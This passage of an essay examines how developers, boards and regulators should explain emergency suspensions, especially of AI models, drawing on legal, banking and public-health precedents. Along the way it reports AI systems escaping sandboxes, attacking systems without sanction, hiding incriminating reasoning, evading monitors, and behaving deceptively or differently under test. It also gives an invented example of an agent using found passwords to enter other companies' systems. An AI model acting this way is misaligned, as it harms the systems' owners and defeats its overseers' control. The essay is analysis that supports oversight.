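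The other suspicion is that a company says "safety" to hide an ordinary reason for a delay, such as a late or disappointing model or a shortage of computing power. OpenAI was open to this suspicion in July 2025, when it delayed its first open-weight model in years. Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He had a good argument for caution, since nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But he gave no finding, so he could have written the same statement if the model had not been ready. When OpenAI released the model that August, it published tests in which its own researchers had trained versions of it to be as harmful as they could, and reported that these stayed below its threshold for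 high risk. Those tests supported the safety explanation better than Altman's statements in July had.

Evidence that existed before the decision, such as dated test results and the planned release date, would answer both suspicions best, along with a record of which runs stopped and when. An outside body could inspect this evidence without publishing it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood broad access to data about the Hugging Face agents, and METR said this greatly strengthened its report. But METR and Redwood were investigating why the agents misbehaved, and their findings do not confirm which training runs OpenAI halted or for how long. A company's later actions are also evidence. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 a month later with no new training, that would suggest the problem had never been deception.

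### A reason written in advance

OpenAI could explain the Astra slowdown overnight because it had published part of the explanation years earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

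A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This rule and much of the case for the remedy were already public in August, so OpenAI needed to supply only its finding and could not credibly be accused of inventing the standard to suit Astra. The Commerce Department had no such published threshold to cite when it suspended Anthropic's models in June.

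By saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra was critical, OpenAI also avoided having to prove it before acting, and its first statement stayed true as the evidence grew. On 1 September it reported that Astra met the threshold. Testers had watched the model chain together new flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer it was running on.

The framework is much vaguer about when work may resume. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal group of its leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra in none.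 But according to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both results could be right, but customers had only OpenAI's own assurance when the delay ended. OpenAI did disclose on the day of release, in *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

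Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone has listed. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved, and Jain could not point to a comparable published threshold for deception.

A company can also change or drop its own thresholds. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its control of them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, eleven days after saying that Astra might have crossed the highest threshold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety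 rules post-Hugging Face* reported. OpenAI had good reason to revise the document, having written most of it when these dangers were theoretical. Still, people may suspect a company that revises a limit just after reaching it. OpenAI could reduce that suspicion by publishing how Astra would rate under both the old and new versions.

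## When is it right to hold reasons back, and what can stand in for them?

A developer with published safety thresholds can tell people which one a model crossed, even when the evidence is too dangerous to publish. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent during testing, the developer should keep the transcript secret, because readers could use it to get the same help. The developer has much less reason to hide that the problem concerned chemical weapons. Attackers gain little from knowing that, and customers need to know it to judge whether withdrawing the model was reasonable.

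### Keeping the details but giving the reason

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, withdraws an AI chemistry assistant after an outside tester gets past its safeguards. It could announce:

> We withdrew Tarn Chem at 4 p.m. today. An outside tester got past its safeguards and obtained usable instructions for making a chemical weapon in 14 of 20 attempts. Under the policy we published in March, we withdraw any model that gives such help even once. We tried blocking the method, but slightly altered versions still worked. We will restore the service when two outside teams have each spent 100 hours trying to get such instructions and failed. We are not publishing the method or naming the weapon.

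Tarn tells customers what type of problem it found, how severe the problem was and which rule it met. It leaves out the two details an attacker would want most, and tells customers so to keep anyone from mistaking this for a full account.

The statement carries some risk, because attackers will learn from it that a method exists, and if the same method works on other companies' models, some will look for it. Tarn should therefore warn those companies first. But Tarn's users will notice the withdrawal anyway, so refusing to give any reason would conceal very little.

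### Details that would help attackers

Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if the maker meets that deadline. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, whose product has the flaw and when the 90 days will end, without giving technical details.

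The deadline stops the maker from citing the danger of disclosure indefinitely while it delays the repair. Other people also eventually need the details to check that the repair works. This approach fits AI models imperfectly, because a developer can block one technique and still have a model that is vulnerable to a variation on it. The developer could instead set a publication date that gives other developers time to test their own models.

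The US Commerce Department cannot justify leaving its June 2026 letter to Anthropic unpublished by citing the danger of helping attackers, because the letter did not describe the bypass.

### Protecting the people who reported a problem

Organisations often learn of a hazard from an employee or a customer. If the employer can work out who reported it, it may retaliate, and colleagues will not report the next problem. Removing names is sometimes not enough. OpenAI's directors kept quiet about some evidence because they feared it would expose the executives who supplied it.

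Confidentiality is a strong reason to hide who reported a problem, but rarely a reason to hide what they reported. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation and publishes the reports after removing identifying details. When American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, they gave the number of patients, their sex and their age range, which gave doctors enough information without identifying anyone. If any detail would identify someone, an organisation can look for evidence it gathered another way, or ask that person what it may publish.

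### Liability and defamation

A company's statement can become evidence against it, first accounts are often wrong, and anyone who accuses a named person of wrongdoing may face a defamation suit. Lawyers therefore tend to advise silence, while communication advisers tend to advise candour. In *Public relations vs. legal strategies in organizational crisis decisions* (1995), Kathy Fitzpatrick and Maureen Rubin studied news coverage of organisations accused of sexual harassment and found that most had followed the legal approach of saying little, denying guilt or shifting blame.

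Saying little may not even keep legal costs down. For *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and was offering a settlement. When the cyclist didn't apologise, 52 per cent were inclined to accept. That rose to 73 per cent when he apologised and took responsibility, but fell to 35 per cent when he only expressed sympathy. An imagined accident between two people is very different from a lawsuit with thousands of claimants, so this is a reason to question the lawyers' advice but not to ignore it.

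A firm can also explain a stop without admitting fault. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took after the accident, partly because firms might otherwise hesitate to take one. The rule does not protect everything the firm says about the measure, so lawyers should still check the wording. The firm can say "Four batteries caught fire while charging, so we have stopped sales", since plaintiffs would probably obtain those facts anyway. It can hold back an accusation such as "Our supplier cut corners" until it has proof.

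### Secrecy while a bank closes

Even a healthy bank cannot repay all its depositors on the same day. If regulators announced that they might close a bank next week, customers would empty it before then. American regulators therefore look for a buyer in secret, usually close the bank on a Friday evening and reopen it on Monday under its new owner. They had to close Silicon Valley Bank in the morning, on Friday 10 March 2023, a day after customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion.

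This is probably the best case for complete silence, since even naming the kind of concern could cause the bank to fail. But that reason no longer applies once the bank has closed. Seven weeks after the closure, the Federal Reserve published a review that faulted both the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, and released records it normally keeps confidential.

A few other interventions share this feature. A developer that plans to withdraw a model because people are misusing it should not announce the date, because the misusers would rush to use it before then. Once the model is withdrawn, that reason for secrecy no longer applies.

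### Fear of panic

Officials also stay quiet because they expect the public to panic, by which they mean that people will behave irrationally and trample one another. The sociologist Lee Clarke blames disaster films for spreading this idea. A bank run is a poor example of this kind of panic, because a depositor who expects the others to withdraw is acting sensibly by withdrawing too.

*Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident* reports that more than 50 years of research has found panic to be very rare in emergencies, and that people are much more likely to help each other. It also warns that officials who withhold information for fear of panic may cause the disorder they want to prevent. In small chemical incidents, for example, people have sometimes refused decontamination when nobody adequately explained why they needed it.

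Some professionals still hold this belief. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites it as the reason stewards at public events use code words to tell each other about a fire. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a review of research, describes how responders who expect panic in a burning hall may withhold a clear warning, putting more lives at risk. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) draw partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks to argue that officials can cause panic and can panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

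Most of this research concerns people in physical danger, not customers who read that a service is gone. Customers can still react in ways that hurt them. For example, some patients with recalled breathing machines would have been in danger if they had stopped using them. The remedy there is a more detailed announcement that tells patients to keep using the machine until they have spoken to a doctor. An official who fears panic should therefore work out what people might do and include advice about it.

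### Showing the evidence only to the company

When an agency cannot publish its evidence, it may still be able to show some of it to the people or companies the decision affects. The leading American case began in March 2012, when Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US military installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted access to the sites and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

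Ralls had been able to present its case to the committee, but it had to guess what worried the officials. In 2014 a federal appeals court found this inadequate because a company cannot answer concerns it has never heard, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014). The court held that the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president prohibited the purchase.

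The ruling has limits. In the court's opinion, *Ralls v CFIUS*, Henderson (2014) wrote that the president did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions, and that the government could withhold classified evidence even if that was the evidence that mattered. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, points out that the court reviewed only the procedure, not whether Ralls was a threat. It also helped Ralls that it had already completed the purchase, so it had property to lose.

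A lower court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The two sides settled in 2015 without releasing the terms, Project Finance reports, so the company got part of the explanation but the public did not. If a government gave a suspended AI developer the same access, the developer could contest the order properly, but its customers would know no more than before.

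### How specific a reason must be

The European Court of Justice asked for more in the case of Yassin Kadi. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed him, at the request of the United States, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. According to the law firm Carter-Ruck (2013), nobody had given him the evidence or even the reasons before the court's first judgment, in 2008. The European Commission then sent him the committee's summary of its reasons and kept him on the list, and Kadi sued again.

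In its second judgment, in July 2013, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, the court said the EU must give "individual, specific and concrete reasons" for such a measure. It then assessed each allegation in the summary. It rejected one as too vague because the allegation was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, with no names or dates. It found the others specific enough. One named a foundation he had helped to run and described its alleged connection to bin Laden.

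But specific reasons also need evidence. Kadi won because the European Commission had only the committee's summary and no evidence to support it, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains. One well-supported reason would have been enough to keep him on the list.

The court also explained how judges should handle secret evidence. The authority cannot withhold it from them on the ground that it is confidential, and they decide whether there is good reason to keep it from the person concerned. If there is, they may let him have a summary. They must also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because he could not reply to it. This is useful outside court too, since an accusation that nobody has been able to contest is weaker than one that survived a reply. The drawback is that court review can be slow. The second judgment came almost twelve years after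 the UN listed Kadi.

### Lawyers who cannot ask their client

Another substitute, used in Britain, is the special advocate. In some cases a court may rely on secret evidence that one party and its lawyers never see. The government's law officers then appoint a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for that party in closed hearings. In late 2025, for example, judges asked lawyers for a co-founder of the protest group Palestine Action to leave while the government presented secret evidence for banning the group, Middle East Eye reported.

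The main criticism is that special advocates do not take instructions from the people they represent. Once they have seen the secret material, they need permission to communicate with those people. The senior judge Lord Bingham compared the task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) quotes an example from Martin Chamberlain, who did this work before he became a judge. If the state alleges that his client met a terrorist on a certain day, he cannot ask whether the client was there or why. The client may have an alibi that neither the advocate nor the court will ever hear.

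The government replies that some claims against it could not go ahead without secret hearings. UK Government's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) cites a review by a retired judge, Sir Duncan Ouseley, who found that the system was meeting its objectives and that most of the fears raised in Parliament had not come true. He also made 20 recommendations, which the government took about a year and a half to respond to. In April 2024, shortly before it did, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel, refused new appointments because they lacked proper support, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024).

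In January 2026 staff from the government's legal department removed files from the safe of a special advocate acting for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo detainee who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. The files came from an earlier case, and she had used them to win rulings in his. Matrix's *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* (2026) reports that Chamberlain, now the judge, found that MI6 lawyers had given the instruction to remove them. He did not conclude that the lawyers' purpose was improper, but he criticised the officials' conduct in five respects. He also ruled that special advocates should normally use such documents only in the case for which they received them.

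### Does an outside reviewer restore trust?

An independent reviewer can see everything and report a verdict to the public, which special advocates cannot do. METR did much the same after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In October 2025, it had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work. METR read passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though it criticised some of the reasoning. That review concerned a risk rather than an incident, but the method also suits a suspension when the evidence cannot be published.

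OpenAI published only a short summary of a law firm's investigation into Sam Altman's dismissal. A reviewer who can publish without the client's approval is more useful to outsiders. The reviewer should also state which questions they examined, so that people don't assume the verdict covers others.

Evidence that endorsement restores trust is limited. Willingness to be vaccinated rose in and around Luxembourg after Europe's medicines regulator vouched for the AstraZeneca vaccine, but several governments announced the same evening that they would resume using it, so the endorsement may not have caused all of the rise. Endorsement could also help a bad decision pass. If people judge openness mostly by cues such as what outside sources say, as de Fine Licht found, an endorsement can win acceptance without anyone reading the evidence.

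Endorsement fails when the audience distrusts the endorser. Chamberlain (2026) recalls in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that some terrorism suspects whom Britain detained after 2001 did not trust their special advocates, because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. Some suspects refused to take part. In 2010 an appeal judge said that the judges who regularly dealt with the system had confidence in it, but their confidence did not answer the suspects' objection. Chamberlain writes that the advocates must be independent of the government and be seen to be so.

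Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the excluded party has almost always chosen the advocate from a list of lawyers with clearance. A company that suspends a model on secret evidence could similarly let its customers or critics choose the reviewer from a list of qualified people who are allowed to see that evidence.

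## How should an emergency action be explained?

Few people can write a good explanation from scratch in an hour, so a lot of the work has to happen before the emergency. Many practitioners use a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and researchers have tested some of its advice.

### What the CDC advises

The introduction to the CDC's *CERC* manual (2018) gives six principles for crisis and emergency risk communication: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The CDC argues that speed matters because people often come to prefer the source they heard from first. An agency can be right without knowing everything, as long as it accurately describes what it knows, what it doesn't know and how it is finding out. Promoting action means giving people something useful to do, which should also calm them.

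The CDC divides an emergency into four phases. During preparation, an agency drafts messages, tests them on the people who will read them, trains its spokespeople and decides who must approve a statement and in what order. In the initial phase, it expresses sympathy, explains the risk simply and tells people how to protect themselves. In the maintenance phase, it adds background, corrects rumours and explains who is at greater risk. In the resolution phase, it records what went well and badly, then revises its plan.

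The CDC also warns against five mistakes: mixed messages from several experts, late information, paternalism, unanswered rumours and public power struggles. American officials made at least three of these mistakes when they restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. They sent mixed messages, released information late and engaged in a public power struggle.

These principles are mainly about explaining a danger. Someone who orders a stop must also explain that choice, so their explanation needs the four parts of a reason: the finding, the rule, the choice of remedy and the condition for lifting the intervention.

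### How far researchers have tested it

Researchers have tested the CDC's method as a whole much less than its popularity suggests. Miller, Collin and colleagues (2021), in *Being First, Being Right, and Being Credible Since 2002*, reviewed research on the method and noted criticism that it was not coherent enough to guide research. Much of this research classifies messages that agencies had already sent. *Public Health Messaging About Dengue on Facebook in Singapore* cites such studies on COVID-19, Zika and Middle East Respiratory Syndrome. These studies can show whether an agency followed the method's principles, but not whether following them helped.

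The phases also assume that a crisis moves in a straight line. *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication and Emotional Appeals* notes that Singapore repeatedly tightened and eased its COVID-19 measures as the virus mutated. AI pauses can recur too, as when OpenAI halted training twice within three months in 2026. The CDC last updated the chapter on communication plans in its *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* in 2014, before most of the experiments on how to communicate uncertainty.

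The World Health Organization's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017) grades the evidence for individual pieces of advice. Its panel found moderate-quality evidence for being explicit about uncertainty, for early and consistent messages from different sources, for avoiding technical language, and for recommending actions that people can realistically take. The panel offered only a "best practice statement" on planning in advance, and it found no evidence about which ways of monitoring messages work best. It made some strong recommendations on moderate or weak evidence because experience suggested clear benefits. This guidance concerns how people protect their health, so applying it to whether they accept a stop is an inference.

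### Before anything happens

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) made an early case that AI developers need plans for restricting models already in use, because tests before release will miss some dangers. The paper's plan has five types of restriction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. A developer with such a list can later explain why it chose one restriction over a milder one. The plan works only for models the developer still controls, not for those whose weights anyone can download.

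An organisation should do four things in advance.

**Developers should publish their triggers for emergency action.** O'Brien and his co-authors want developers to decide beforehand which findings will lead to which actions. For example, if there were evidence that somebody had used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer would hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to safety-critical users. Publishing the triggers also helps afterwards, as it did when OpenAI explained its Astra slowdown overnight. The evidence for this step comes from cases rather than experiments.

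**The explanation should name the people who can decide.** O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team consults the plan and shuts the model down on her own authority. The advice to name them rests on judgement, but it is hard to see a good argument against it.

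Organisations should draft and test their statements before an emergency. They can write everything except the finding in advance, including the rule, the advice to customers and where updates will appear. Testing a draft on a few readers can catch misleading wording, such as the CDC's reference in 2021 to a "small number" of blood clots.

In practitioners' judgement, it helps to rehearse awkward situations, such as a journalist calling before the statement is ready. *A Systematic Review of Literature on Effectiveness of Training* (Miller, Sellnow et al., 2017) found 24 studies of training in emergency communication, but most had no comparison group, and the reviewers had at best moderate confidence in the results.

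O'Brien and his co-authors also suggest that developers put the right to suspend a model in customers' contracts and agree on backup systems with customers whose work affects people's safety. A developer that has done both is under less pressure to restart the model too early.

### The first hour

The organisation should stop the hazard first, then issue a holding statement within an hour. Experiments on early self-disclosure support speaking before anyone else does, and experiments on detail support being specific. Neither set of experiments compared waiting an hour with waiting a day, so the one-hour target is a rule of thumb.

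Staff should hear about an emergency action before the public does, or at the same time, because research suggests that employees trust their employer more when it is the first to tell them about a crisis. In a large company, a message to all staff may leak within minutes, so it is safer to release the staff and public messages together. O'Brien and colleagues would contact customers in order of risk. A mental health service that runs on the model would get a direct message first, while an individual subscriber could learn from an email or a public announcement. Anyone the hazard has already harmed should hear before all of these groups, though this order is a matter of judgement.

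Everyone who answers questions should have the same text, in line with the WHO's advice on consistency. Coombs recommends that the organisation post on its own online channels, since people who get their news from social media may hear from the organisation before they hear from journalists.

An organisation can disclose a problem without knowing who caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in to its systems, it did not identify OpenAI as the source and said it was unclear whether the attack had affected customer data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

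### The first day

The organisation should publish a fuller notice within a day. The table lists what the notice should contain and how well the evidence supports each item.

| Item | Support |
|---|---|
| The finding | Good: workplace studies found that adequate explanations reduce resistance |
| How sure the organisation is | Good: giving a numerical range costs little trust |
| The rule it applied | Moderate: follows from the same workplace studies, and from cases |
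| Who is affected and what they should do | Moderate, by the WHO's grading |
| What it is withholding, and why | Judgement, drawing on court decisions about secret evidence |
| The lifting condition | Judgement, drawing on cases such as the Boeing 787 grounding |
| The time of the next update | Practitioners' judgement |

Organisations are most often vague about the condition for lifting an emergency action. Condon reported that when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is confident. OpenAI also listed repairs and tests it would complete first, which was much better because people could later ask whether it had done them.

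### After the first day

The organisation should publish each update when it promised to, even if there is no news. Practitioners advise this because a missed update looks like concealment.

When a published fact turns out to be wrong, the correction should give the old version, the new version and the reason for the change. Anthropic did much of this in 2026. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, it later found it had missed a batch of transcripts. It then disclosed a fourth case, from January, in a report that also revisited the first three.

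People also need a way to challenge the decision, and someone other than the person who made it should respond by a stated date. The most useful challenges to the withdrawal of an AI model are probably that the facts are wrong or that a customer, such as a hospital, needs an exception. The law often requires a prompt review of emergency orders, but for a company acting voluntarily, this step is a matter of judgement.

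Finally, the organisation should publish a full report. O'Brien and colleagues recommend asking what caused the incident and why earlier checks missed it. They also suggest inviting outside auditors or even competitors to take part. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its account of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

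### A worked example

Suppose Tarn, the invented company with the chemistry assistant, also sells an AI agent called Tarn Clerk, which pays invoices for small businesses. One Tuesday, Tarn's monitoring shows that Clerk has entered another company's accounting system. A poor first statement would be:

> Out of an abundance of caution, we have temporarily paused Tarn Clerk while we make some security improvements. Your safety is our highest priority. We apologise for any inconvenience and look forward to welcoming you back soon.

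None of the three sentences gives any part of a reason. "Security improvements" could describe routine maintenance, so customers who later hear about the break-in will think that Tarn hid it. Customers also don't learn that they should change their passwords.

A good first statement is only a little longer.

| Sentence | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| "At 2.10 p.m. today we switched off Tarn Clerk for all customers." | What has stopped |
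| "It had logged in to another company's accounting system with a password it found in an email, which nobody had asked it to do." | Finding |
| "Our policy is to suspend any agent that enters a system without permission." | Rule |
| "We switched it off everywhere because we don't yet know why it did this or how often." | Choice of remedy |
| "Please make urgent payments by hand, and change any password that appears in your emails." | Advice |
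| "Ines Moreau, our head of security, made this decision, and we will post an update here by 10 a.m. tomorrow." | Who decided; next update |

The lifting condition is missing because Tarn has not yet worked out what test Clerk should pass. Leaving it for the next day is better than promising something vague.

The day-one notice appears on Wednesday morning.

| Sentence | What it supplies |
|---|---|
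| "In the past month Clerk entered four companies' systems without permission, each time with a password from a customer's email." | Finding |
| "We have searched 60 per cent of its records and expect the total to be between four and ten." | How sure Tarn is of the finding |
| "The policy we published in January requires us to suspend an agent that does this even once." | Rule |
| "We considered blocking only its log-ins, but Clerk can do almost nothing without them." | Choice of remedy |
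| "We will restore it when it has done 5,000 test jobs with stray passwords in view and used none, and an outside firm has repeated the test." | Lifting condition |
| "We have told the four companies, and are not naming them because they asked us not to." | What Tarn is withholding, and why |
| "If you think we are wrong, or cannot manage without Clerk, request a review on your account page, and someone outside the security team will reply within two working days." | Route to challenge |
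| "We will post the next update at noon on Friday, even if the search is still running." | Next update |

The lifting condition lets outsiders judge how much safety Tarn is promising. If a test produces no failures in *n* attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Every test job contains a stray password, so 5,000 clean jobs would put the limit at about 1 in 1,700 for jobs of that kind. If only one real job in 100 contains a stray password, the limit across all jobs is about 1 in 170,000. For a product that does, say, 20,000 jobs a day, that means at worst roughly one break-in every eight days.

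Customers may well find that too many and ask for a longer test. The calculation also assumes that the test jobs resemble real ones and that Clerk doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. O'Brien and his co-authors raise the possibility that deceptive models do.

On Friday, Tarn finishes its search. It has found eleven companies, one more than its upper estimate, and it corrects the figure that day. Three weeks later, it publishes the notice of return.

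| Sentence | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| "Tarn Clerk is available again from 9 a.m. today." | What has changed |
| "It did 5,000 test jobs without using a stray password, and Halden, an outside testing firm, got the same result." | Lifting condition, now met |
| "We had trained Clerk to finish jobs, but not to leave other people's passwords alone." | Finding: the cause |
| "It entered eleven companies' systems, not ten at most as we first estimated, because our first search missed some records." | Finding, corrected |
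| "It now asks you before logging in anywhere new, which will slow some jobs." | Choice of remedy: what replaces the suspension |
| "If it enters a system without permission again, we will suspend it under the same policy." | Rule |
| "We will publish our full report on 30 April." | Final report |

This notice needs all four parts because restarting is a decision too. Customers who accepted the suspension may doubt that Clerk is ready.

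### When a board removes a leader

A board can rarely set a numerical trigger for dismissing its chief executive, but it can write down what the chief executive must tell it and when, so that a breach is easy to explain. It can fairly keep its plans secret until the dismissal, but should use that time to check its evidence and draft the announcement. The successor should read the evidence and agree to defend the decision before accepting the job. The board should also call its most important business partners shortly before the announcement. OpenAI's directors did not give Microsoft's chief executive such a call.

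The board should rely on facts that directors know first-hand, which are safer in court and don't expose staff who complained. An invented board might write:

> Twice this year our chief executive launched a product without telling us, although our rules require a week's notice. We warned her in writing in May, and last week she did it again. We cannot supervise the company if we learn about its products from the news. Her reply to these points appears below. Tom Achebe, who has read our evidence, takes over today. An outside lawyer will review our decision, and we will publish the findings by June.

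The first two sentences state the rule and the finding. The warning and the remark about supervision explain why the board chose this remedy. A dismissal normally has no condition under which it would be lifted, so the board commits to a review instead. If it is paying the chief executive to leave, it should also explain the terms, which McDonald's failed to do. This advice is a judgement based on a handful of dismissals, and a board that followed all of it could still lose if the staff had somewhere else to go.

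### When a regulator gives the order

A regulator should publish its reasons when it delivers the order, or the company will explain the order first, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The order and the public notice should give the same reasons, unlike Italy's order against ChatGPT and the statement about it, which gave different ones. If the law the regulator is using covers only part of its concern, it should explain the rest too.

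One named official should answer questions, and colleagues should not brief journalists anonymously. If the law requires the regulator to publish the company's objections, the regulator should answer them in the same document, because an owner who reads two contradictory instructions may follow neither.

The company needs to know what would lift the order so that it can comply, and users need to know so that they can plan. Users usually have no right to appeal against an order addressed to a company, but the regulator can invite them to submit evidence, such as evidence of harm from losing the product, and respond to it in its next update. These steps come mostly from cases, though the WHO's evidence on consistency supports giving a single account.

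### What explaining costs

Writing an explanation takes time, and the engineers who understand the fault are also the ones trying to fix it. Someone else should write the explanation, and nobody should postpone the emergency stop to finish it. If the approvers can't agree on a sentence within the hour, that sentence can go in the next day's notice.

Coombs notes that managers hesitate to apologise for legal reasons, and O'Brien and colleagues list legal risk among the reasons developers may be slow to restrict a model. The riskiest sentence in Tarn's notices is the one about training, because the eleven companies could quote it in court as evidence of carelessness. A lawyer might reasonably ask Tarn to leave that sentence for the final report, when Tarn is surer of the cause. The notices should still give the number of break-ins, because the companies need it to protect themselves, even though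 some may sue sooner as a result.

**Reasons that prove wrong.** The best evidence comes from *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things officials did not yet know. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

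Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the official equally, so admitting uncertainty did not reduce trust. Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had read the confident version. Willingness to take the vaccine followed the same pattern. The uncertain announcement helped even though the true figure lay outside its range. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises produced the benefit. The participants also had nothing at stake.

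If the finding itself turns out to be wrong, the organisation should lift the stop and admit the mistake. Suppose Tarn discovered that a customer had given Clerk the password after all, and that no other break-ins had occurred. It should restore Clerk that day, publish what its monitoring had shown on Tuesday, and explain why that had looked like a break-in. If Tarn found a different fault and wanted to keep Clerk switched off, it should announce a new decision with its own date and reason, not use the new fault to justify Tuesday's suspension.
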